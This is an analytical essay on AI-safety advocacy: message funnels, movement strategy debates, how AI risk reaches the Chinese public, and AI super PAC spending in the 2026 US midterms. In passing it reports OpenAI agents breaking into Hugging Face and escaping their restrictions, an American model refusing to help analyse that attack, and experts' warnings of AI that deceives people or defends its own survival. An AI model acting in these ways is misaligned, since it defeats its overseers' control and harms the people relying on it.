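| Step | People left | Share who continue |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the video | 1,000,000 | Invented starting number |
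| Follow the link | 10,000 | 1% (invented) |
| Give an email address | 3,000 | 30% (invented) |
| Open the next email | 1,176 | 39.2% (industry average) |
| Send a message | 176 | 15% (invented) |

The last rate is probably too high. In a survey by IDEA (2025), a research institute at Ohio State University, 21.7% of respondents said they had contacted Congress in the past year. The institute warns that people over-report such contact and cites other estimates of 8% to 15%. Those figures cover every subject over a whole year, so the rate for AI alone would be lower, but people who open an email about AI are more motivated than most.

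If each of the 176 people writes to one representative and two senators, Congress gets 528 messages. If those people are spread evenly over the 435 House districts, more than half of House offices would get no message. In Britain, ControlAI needed 1,000 to 2,000 emails for each additional legislator's signature. At that rate, the 528 messages from a million views would produce between a quarter and a half of one signature.

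Most people drop out at the link, but this does little harm, and they may have learned something from the video. The thin spread across districts is a bigger problem, which local chapters or advertising in a few chosen districts could reduce. Sending more messages is unlikely to help. According to FiscalNote's *Beyond the Send*, the main finding of a 2026 study of advocacy campaigns is that more messages aren't earning more attention.

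*Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) recommends more personal kinds of pressure. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, thinks most people already want AI companies to slow down but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. The first of Wiblin's seven suggestions is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about one's concerns, because people judge which views are reasonable by listening to people they trust. The next two are to post on social media and to write to, call and visit elected representatives. Wiblin thinks politicians especially fear blame for a disaster they were warned about, so even an unanswered letter would have some value. This is plausible, but Wiblin's evidence mostly covers public opinion, not which of these actions work.

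### One demand or many

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour set out ControlAI's single demand, an international ban on developing superintelligence. They think $50 million a year would give the group a concrete chance of winning a ban within a few years. The version on the forum LessWrong, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, puts that chance at 10%, and readers objected that a footnote attributes the probabilities mostly to gut feeling.

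A simple demand is easier to keep intact as a group grows. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a membership group called Firebell, which people would join by endorsing one statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency. Grace wants a single statement partly to keep the message from drifting. Members would "make noise", for example by talking to relatives at Thanksgiving or ringing bells outside AI labs.

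Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that warnings about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will. Leicht worries that a movement covering every issue would drop extinction when legislators start to bargain. Citizens who write their own letters tend to mix the issues. Resistbot's *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, which had 135 signers, asks for the superintelligence ban, an AI "kill switch", and attention to data centers' water use and the Trump administration's AI dealings with China. So a group with one demand will probably attract fewer people, but it can more easily tell whether a legislator has agreed.

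### Insiders or a mass base

For years, people who worried about catastrophic risk from AI mostly talked to researchers, executives and officials. Leicht still thinks these campaigners' main assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organized constituencies will shape the legislation. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the idea that the public is a "wild and crazy god" that campaigners would be unwise to mobilize.

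In the discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, ControlAI agreed that the problem needs a strong public movement and said its plan focuses on informing both the public and lawmakers. A reader still objected that the plan treats a conflict of interests as a lack of information. The reader argued that if companies understand the danger and go ahead anyway, informing people isn't enough, and somebody has to have the power to stop them.

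Time may matter more than either argument. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence perhaps by early 2028 if nothing slows it down, so a pause may have to come within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic therefore favors pressing the AI companies directly and lobbying California's government, and would lobby in Washington only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

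In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) also thinks there is little time to slow AI down, but concludes that donors should fund grassroots groups within weeks. Gates, who founded one such group, Humans in Control, argues that they have received far less funding than other parts of AI safety, and that the shortage makes them too cautious to act. Gates also concedes that grassroots work takes time. The Big Ask needed 18 months to get a climate bill onto the British government's agenda, even though the public already accepted the issue. If Jurkovic's dates are right, a mass movement that starts now will probably be too late to affect the first decisions, but it could still affect later ones.

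### How disruptive to be

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, over a podcast remark about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

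Stop AI, a separate group from PauseAI, has used civil disobedience, blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Research on other movements offers only partial evidence on whether such tactics help or hurt moderate groups. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, because the moderates then seemed less extreme. Radical aims did not have this effect.

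Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory when they surveyed British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group, so the protest may not have caused the change.

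Violence by protesters seems to have a different effect. Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent Black protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote share in nearby counties, while violent ones pushed white voters toward the Republicans in 1968. Moderate AI groups may also benefit less from radical protest than Friends of the Earth did, because few Americans could name a moderate group to compare with the radical ones.

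### Both parties or one

Campaigners also disagree about whether to work with both parties. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) distinguishes an "AI Safety" faction, which thinks both parties have to take responsibility for the issue, from "AI Populists", who want to make it politically damaging to accept the industry's money and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. The first approach suits a Senate where most bills need 60 votes. The second can draw on an existing organization and voters who already distrust billionaires, but it gives Republicans a reason to oppose whatever Democrats propose. Most Republicans backed by AI safety funding lost in November 2026, but it was a bad year for Republicans generally.

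### Donors, companies and would-be overseers

Critics on the right say that the movement is not really grassroots. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in *The Stanford Review*, alleges that effective altruists, who try to do the most good through quantitative reasoning, ran a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Much of the article is about *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter in which employees of AI companies asked the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter, and Wang traces their leaders and funders to effective altruism through past jobs, donations and forum accounts.

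Wang shows that many of these people know one another and share donors, but this isn't evidence that the network created the public's concern. Independent pollsters had found large majorities worried about AI months earlier, and no one in the network could have planned for OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Some of the links are also weak. One runs through the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and so is unlikely to be part of a plot against it.

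The charge more fairly describes how the larger groups work. ControlAI has a professional staff and a mailing list, and the people on the list don't choose the group's demands. If Gates is right about funding, donors have neglected the local groups that best fit the word "grassroots". Campaigners make a similar accusation against their opponents. Wiblin says bot farms flood social media with posts against regulation, though without knowing who pays for them.

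Funding creates another problem, because a campaign that stopped the leading AI companies could shrink the fortunes that pay for it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of funding, which could reach $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI.

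Critics draw opposite conclusions from campaign groups' ties to the AI industry. Investors who oppose regulation argue that it protects established companies from smaller rivals, and they can point to Anthropic's $40 million gift to the pro-regulation group Public First Action. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, fears that the movement will be too gentle with the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Both criticisms apply better to groups that want safety standards than to PauseAI or ControlAI, because a halt to the most advanced AI would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than any small competitor. The March protesters also demonstrated outside Anthropic's office.

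Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) accuses safety groups of seeking power for themselves. In its account, safety organizations publicize alarming incidents, donors subsidize journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for evaluators from the same circle. An evaluator who lobbies for mandatory evaluation does have a conflict of interest. But the foundation relies heavily on guilt by association, for example by citing one researcher's 2021 proposals for handling Donald Trump's Facebook account. ControlAI describes itself as strictly non-partisan, and the ban it demands would leave evaluators with fewer advanced systems to evaluate.

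Other critics think the alarm itself is unjustified. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) satirizes it by imagining a country that neglects the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and pays eccentrics to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Greenwood has a point about expertise and the neglect of ordinary risks. Grace answers that regulating too much would do very little harm compared with regulating too little, but this will persuade only people who already find the danger credible. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence against Greenwood's view, because real agents escaped their restrictions.

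Campaigners sometimes overstate their case. Food & Water Watch tells visitors that "top AI scientists" put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%, but the only source its letter gives for that number is a social media post by one Anthropic scientist. Nobody can measure that probability, and other experts put it far lower.

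## Who can raise AI risk with the Chinese public

Chinese news sites discuss AI escaping human control quite openly, but Chinese law restricts organizing people around the issue, and most American campaign methods depend on organizing. Scientists, journalists, filmmakers and the Communist Party are therefore best placed to raise AI risk with the Chinese public, though few of them ask the public to press the government for anything.

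### What the law allows

Residents of Chengdu who wanted to start a local chapter like PauseAI's would have to register with the civil affairs department. Under regulations that date from 1998, they would need at least 50 members and usually an official body to sponsor them. Officials can refuse if a similar association already exists in the area. A registered association cannot open regional branches, so the group couldn't build a national network of chapters. Some academic societies in science and engineering can register without a sponsor, but a group that wanted to halt AI development would be unlikely to qualify. A student club is easier to start, because it needs only its university's approval as long as it stays on campus.

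Foreign groups are restricted even more. Since 2017, a foreign nonprofit has had to either register an office with the police, which again requires an official Chinese sponsor, or run a temporary project of up to a year through a Chinese partner. The law lets it work on subjects such as education, science, health and the environment. It may not raise money in mainland China or engage in or fund political activities, and it generally may not recruit members. Chinese people may not take money from an unregistered foreign group to act on its behalf, so ControlAI couldn't simply pay someone in Shanghai to hand out leaflets. Exchanges between universities and research institutes fall under separate rules, which is probably one reason so much contact about AI risk takes that form.

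The constitution guarantees freedom of assembly, but a 1989 law requires the organizers of a march or rally to ask the police for permission five days ahead and to submit their slogans, route and expected numbers. The police can refuse on grounds of public security, and they rarely approve protests. People may not organize or join a protest in a city where they don't live. They may petition the government, but a large group bringing the same grievance to a petition office in person can send no more than five representatives.

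Individuals can write about AI risk online through accounts that platforms have tied to their real identities, but only licensed organizations may publish news or commentary on public affairs. Content rules that took effect in 2020 ban rumors that disturb social order and direct platforms to discourage exaggerated headlines. An article explaining why superintelligence might be dangerous is usually fine, but a post urging everyone to phone a ministry on Monday and demand a halt is much riskier, because censors tend to be harsher on attempts to organize people than on criticism.

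### The Chinese vocabulary

Several key terms carry different associations in Chinese than in English.

| English term | Chinese term | Meaning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Safety; security | 安全 (*anquan*) | One word for both |
| Existential risk | 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*) | "Survival risk", which could also suggest a company going under |
| Loss of control | 失控 (*shikong*) | An everyday phrase, also used for a skidding car |
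| AGI | 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) | "General-purpose AI" |
| Superintelligence | 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*) | "Super intelligence" |
| Intelligence explosion | 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*) or 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) | "Explosion", or the looser "burst" |
| Alignment | 对齐 (*duiqi*) | "Lining up" |

The double meaning of *anquan*, which covers both "safety" and "security", matters most. In English, "AI safety" suggests a laboratory checking whether a model is dangerous, while "AI security" suggests hackers or spies. Chinese uses the same phrase for both. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that this blurs the line between the risks of advanced AI, public safety and the security of the regime. A scientist can benefit from this, because the party already tells officials to balance development with *anquan*. But an official who hears about an *anquan* problem may respond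 with more censorship, which would do nothing to keep a powerful model under control.

The Chinese term for existential risk still sounds foreign. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found it mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research, such as a long newspaper review of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in 2022. The official English version of a 2023 Chinese government document describes the survival of civilization as an "existential issue", but the Chinese adjective means only "actual" or "realistic". Foreign readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the Chinese government had adopted the concept of existential risk.

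More recently, the term has reached a wider audience. In August 2026 the web portal Sina published Yu (2026), *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Existential risk to humanity and frontier AI research"), a column meant to explain it in plain language. Yu took the definition from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and described an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research compress ten years of progress into a year or less. Almost all the research Yu drew on was British or American.

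The Chinese term for superintelligence, *chaoji zhineng*, has since become more ambiguous. *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"; Mei, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mei presents the change as part of American strategic competition. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry had already said it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term. A Chinese reader who sees *chaoji zhineng* in a headline may now think of American industrial policy rather than a machine far more capable than people. "Loss of control" is probably the safest term for a general audience, because it is easy to understand and Chinese leaders use it too.

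### Scientists and their institutions

Some of China's leading computer scientists describe catastrophic risk as starkly as American campaigners do. Yi Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, warned in 2025 that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people". Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, warning of AI that harms people to defend its own "right to survive". They also quote a paper by Peking University computer scientists who expected an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe by default.

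It's less clear how much of this reached ordinary people in China. Zeng addressed diplomats in 2023, and in April 2026 he spoke on Bernie Sanders's panel, where he said there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI's list cites mostly English-language outlets for Yao and Zeng, partly because MIRI campaigns against superintelligence and wants to show Americans that China would cooperate. Chinese scientists also give talks and interviews in Chinese, but there are no good figures on how many people see them.

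Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that explains Chinese views on AI safety to foreigners, runs a website that MIRI uses as a source. It also worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross. This work is useful but aimed mainly at developers and specialists.

The China AI Safety and Development Association has a similar audience. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that leading Chinese experts launched it in February 2025, with government support, as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The launch took place on the sidelines of a summit in Paris, where the association proposed international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks". Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan help lead it. The association doesn't seem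 to have run any campaign aimed at ordinary Chinese people.

Official backing gives these scientists access to government but not much power there. Lee thinks people who work on frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industry ministries. Chinese AI companies also have little reason to discuss these risks publicly. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for them without publishing the results, and that developers worry more about breaking rules on political content.

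Xi Jinping reaches more people than any scientist. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates another passage, in which he called for systems of law, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Editors and scientists who want to discuss the danger can now quote him. Lee reasonably asks whose control Xi means.

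### News, video and science fiction

The Hugging Face break-in got lively coverage in China. About a week after the break-in, the website of the party journal *Qiushi* published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI runs out of control?"), a commentary by Zhong (2026) in a popular style that someone who knew nothing about AI could follow. Zhong compared the agents to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary also covered *The Terminator*, Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that fills the planet with paperclips, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely. For the other side, Zhong quoted Yann LeCun's view that people are projecting their own behavior onto machines.

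In September, Chinese state media relayed new warnings from Anthropic researchers. The *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, reported their fear that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and another state-run site carried the story under a headline about a "Doomsday Warning", as translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). The same day, the popular news site Guancha published *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm", 2026), a long explanation of an essay by the scientist. It described AI researchers as gardeners in a vast greenhouse of data, growing something they can't fully explain, and reported that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor and align AI. China blocks X, where much of the American argument took place, so Chinese outlets largely decide how much of that argument people in China hear.

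Most of this coverage presents the danger as American. Zhong blamed the break-in on weak American oversight. *AI失控，反噬开始* ("AI runs out of control, and the backlash begins"), an article by He (2026) in the Guangzhou magazine *South Reviews*, accused American AI companies of spreading panic about doomsday to justify their own power. It also reported that an American model refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack, and that Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to stop it. Readers could come away frightened of American AI but content with China's, so such coverage may raise awareness and concern without producing any demand for new Chinese rules.

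Online creators post many explainers about AI on Chinese video platforms, but there seem to be no published counts of how many discuss catastrophic risk or how many people watch them. Large platforms display the real names of creators who cover public affairs and have more than 500,000 followers, which gives those creators a reason to be careful. Writers who publish abroad have more freedom but probably fewer readers in China. One is the science writer Fang Zhouzi, who posts in Chinese on an American newsletter platform. Fang (2026) told readers in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great is the danger of AI, really?") that people who fear extinction have seen too much science fiction, but that disasters from AI running out of control are increasingly likely.

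Films have probably reached far more people than any of these writers. *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023) earned about 4 billion yuan in China, or roughly 80 million tickets at 50 yuan each. In it, a computer called MOSS concludes that the best way to preserve human civilization is to destroy humanity. A state-owned studio helped produce the film, so officials evidently don't object to the idea in fiction. Novels also supply some of the vocabulary. He describes American executives as wanting to be the "swordholder", a character in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy who alone can trigger the destruction of two civilizations.

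People can know such stories without believing them. Lily Kuo writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) that doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. She suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. That wouldn't help much against an AI that had already copied itself to computers in other countries.

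### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official warning so far appeared in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, which few ordinary people read. On November 16, 2026, it published Qing's (2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence burst", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and risks to human survival could even emerge.

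All of this takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing gives more space to fake recordings of politicians, cyberattacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the lack of computing power in poor countries. The recommendations include setting red lines, keeping AI under human control and leaving industry room to experiment, but the essay never proposes slowing AI down. Qing also suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief.

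Cadres, as the party calls its officials, read *Qiushi* partly to learn what the leadership considers important and which language is acceptable. The essay only has to show a provincial official that loss of control is a respectable topic for a work plan. It doesn't need to frighten officials or explain the danger in detail. A writer addressing the public, by contrast, has to make the danger vivid and believable, as Zhong tried to do in July.

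On November 27, the journal's website published a shorter version, Qiushi Online's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), with a code for sharing it by phone. The short version keeps the sentence about human survival but omits the recommendations, so it is mostly a list of problems. It is still written in dense official prose, and few people outside the party are likely to share it.

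*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. His comment is about what official outlets will print and doesn't mean that policy has changed. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view.

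In a September essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He put deepfakes and influence operations first and didn't mention human extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). Chen runs a powerful ministry, so his essay may be a better guide than Qing's sentence to what the government will do. But Qing's sentence is still valuable to scientists and editors, because it's much easier for them to repeat a warning that *Qiushi* has already printed.

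### Strategies that could work within these limits

Chinese experts are probably best placed to raise AI risk with the Chinese public, speaking in Chinese at Chinese universities and conferences and on Chinese television. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority and not as a foreign demand. Chan compares AI risk to climate change, which China's leaders began to treat as a real danger in the late 2000s. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because cutting emissions also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gas and helped it build huge new industries, while slowing AI would bring no such benefits. Experts may also keep quiet if they think they will lose access to officials by speaking plainly.

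Climate campaigners also had opportunities that AI campaigners lack. Gittings observes that Chinese environmental groups find it safer to challenge local policies than national ones, and that they have less freedom now than in the 2000s. A local official can fix a polluting factory but not loss of control over AI, and the government has made rapid adoption of AI a national goal.

Starting with fraud, jobs or danger to minors would avoid some of these difficulties. Fraud looks like the safest topic, because people have already encountered it and the security ministry also worries about deepfakes. Protecting minors is an established official cause. Jobs are more delicate, since worried workers might organize. The objection to American campaigns is even stronger in China, because rules against deepfakes may do nothing except strengthen controls on speech. A scientist could try to connect fraud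 to broader AI risk by explaining that a model able to deceive fraud victims might also deceive the engineers who test it.

Expert exchange carries less political risk. CISS, the Tsinghua center that surveyed the public about security threats, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 statement from another series of dialogues, in which Chinese and Western scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". These meetings let Chinese scientists examine and debate the evidence away from the press. They don't raise public awareness directly, but experts who leave convinced that the risks are serious can brief officials and talk to journalists.

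Translated books can explain at length the argument that AI poses an existential risk, and works by Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell have appeared in Chinese. Only state-approved publishers can issue them, which limits their content but also makes them respectable. Unlike an organization, a book doesn't need a membership list or a permit. However, these books mostly reach educated readers who are already curious, and they reinforce the impression that existential risk is a Western idea.

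### When a warning looks like a trap

Foreign backing could easily discredit any of these efforts. Lee reports that when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

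This suspicion has some basis. Amodei also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so a Chinese official may well think a rival is asking China to stop while trying to keep it from catching up. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the international network of AI safety institutes excluded Chinese institutions, and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Tsinghua's CISS insists in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) that AI governance should not become an instrument of "technological containment".

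Some American advice on raising AI risk in China would be counterproductive. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". A Chinese reader who saw that phrase would have good reason to distrust the next frightening article about AI, even one by a Chinese scientist. A scientist who accepted foreign money to write such an article could also be breaking the law, and might bring suspicion on colleagues who had taken none.

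But officials have rejected the proposed slowdown more clearly than they have denied the danger. Xi spoke of loss of control two months before the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal, and *Qiushi* printed its warning two months after. Foreign groups would therefore do better to publish good evidence which Chinese scientists can check, and let those scientists say what China should do.

No published study shows that awareness work in China has changed what the public thinks about catastrophic risk. The news articles, talks, books and films reached people, but there are no surveys of opinion from before and after. Even the claim that a Chinese messenger works better than a foreign one is untested. Researchers could test it by giving two randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to a Tsinghua professor for one group and an American executive for the other.

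## AI in the 2026 American elections and local votes on data centers

Unlike people in China, Americans who want to change AI policy can spend money on changing who writes the law. Both the AI industry and its critics tried this in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. The industry's candidates lost most of the close races, and voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. The local votes are good evidence of what residents wanted, but the races for Congress are much weaker evidence of public opinion on AI because Democrats won almost everywhere that year.

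### How a super PAC turns money into policy

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or plan its advertising with their campaigns. Campaigns get around the rule against joint planning by posting the messages they want advertised on a public web page, called a redbox, where friendly groups can find them.

The donors usually care about a vote in Congress that may come a year or more after the election. To influence it, the super PAC rewards some candidates with supportive ads and punishes others with attack ads. Winners it helped have a reason to listen to it, and the defeat of candidates it attacked warns other politicians. A House member who is unsure about a bill to require AI testing may vote no because she remembers what happened to a colleague, even if no super PAC ever spent money in her district.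 This influence is hard to measure because a super PAC doesn't need to spend money against members who yield to the threat.

Just before the election, Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two largest AI networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on ads that largely avoided AI. Avoiding the subject makes sense for the industry, since most voters want the regulation it opposes. But voters who saw only those ads couldn't have been judging AI when they voted.

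A super PAC can also back candidates who were going to win anyway. This earns it some goodwill and improves its win record, but doesn't show that the PAC can defeat anyone.

### Who spent what in 2026

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, announcing more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a single federal AI law that would preempt state laws. Fourteen months later it was struggling, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It had received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Conway reportedly regretted giving, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. The group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Together, these sums are about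 half of what it announced, so much of the promised money may never have arrived.

Three other groups spent against the industry's candidates or for its critics. Public First, which Anthropic funds, wants binding rules for the most advanced AI and supports candidates of both parties. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together belong to the faction that Gage calls AI Populists, and their ads were about AI itself.

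| Group | Who is behind it | Reported spending | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors and OpenAI's president | $28.4 million by mid-October | Lost three close races; won one in Florida and several safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers | Probably over $20 million | Four Democrats won; one of five Republicans won |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, unions of teachers and professors | $1.2 million by mid-October against Leading the Future's candidates | All five targets lost |
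| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, a Kamala Harris campaign veteran, and Karthik Ganapathy | $4 million announced | All six targets lost |

The Public First figure is the $50 million that Curi reported for both groups minus Leading the Future's spending. The records are for the candidates Gage names.

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million by Gage's count, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist side. These figures are approximate, since the industry total is slightly lower than what Hashim and Irwin had reported for Leading the Future alone three weeks earlier. Still, the groups that wanted regulation clearly spent more. Elon Musk, the year's largest donor, gave more than $400 million, mostly to help Republicans, and gained very little from it. Both sides of the AI debate spent far less than he did.

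### Alex Bores and the limits of a result

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, more than it spent on any other reported target and about 29% of its total spending by mid-October. Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, and lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

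The simplest explanation for Bores's loss is that the spending against him worked, but he might have lost without the hostile ads. Primaries have many candidates, and many factors affect the result. In this one, Lasher had once worked for the congressman who was retiring from the seat. The attacks might even have helped Bores, though not enough for him to win, by making a little-known legislator famous as the man the AI industry feared. The result is consistent with all of these explanations. To choose between them, researchers would need polls from before and after the ads appeared, or a comparison of voters who saw many of the ads with similar voters who saw few.

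The result also can't show what the district thought about AI. Hashim and Irwin note that Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so a Democrat who wanted strict rules could have voted for either man. Leading the Future's spending failed if the aim was to elect a friendlier representative. It may still have frightened other legislators for a while, if that was the aim, but only their later votes could show this.

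Two other legislators who had written AI bills won House seats. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI legislation, won in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored an early AI law in Colorado, won there. Public First supported both. Together, the three races give legislators less reason to be afraid than the Manhattan race alone does.

### Money or the Democratic wave

Everyone on the winning side claimed credit in November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The populist groups could point to a perfect record, 11 wins in 11 attempts. (They defeated ten people, because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.)

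Another explanation for these results is that 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists seven Senate seats that Democrats took from them, including the party's first Senate win in Kansas since 1932. Democrats also flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage names 24 candidates whom AI groups backed or opposed in the general election. Seventeen of the 18 Republicans lost, and five of the six Democrats won. Someone who knew only each candidate's party, and not who paid for the ads, would have guessed 22 of the 24 results correctly.

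In Florida's 25th district, the two big networks backed opposing candidates. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First. His win is easier to explain by a good year for Democrats than by a public revolt against the AI industry. But a good year for Democrats can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

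The best evidence that AI mattered comes from South Carolina. Leading the Future's network spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to help Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads that called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Democrats rarely contest seriously. The money may have hurt Graham more than it helped her, because it made it easier for Andrews to present her as the industry's candidate. But Andrews also campaigned on the cost of living and corruption, and voters who were angry about those issues had enough reason to switch without AI.

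Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster to look for a more general pattern. By the morning after the election, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who survived in similar districts were also boosters. If 87% of all vulnerable Republicans were boosters, being one would have made no difference.

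Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats gained nothing by attacking them. Campaigns may also have run these ads mostly in difficult districts. A convincing test would compare candidates in similar places who did and didn't advertise on AI, measuring how far each ran ahead of or behind their party.

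### How 56% and "few votes" can both be true

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage, who cites Politico. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. These statements are compatible, because an issue can be a major factor in a vote without deciding it.

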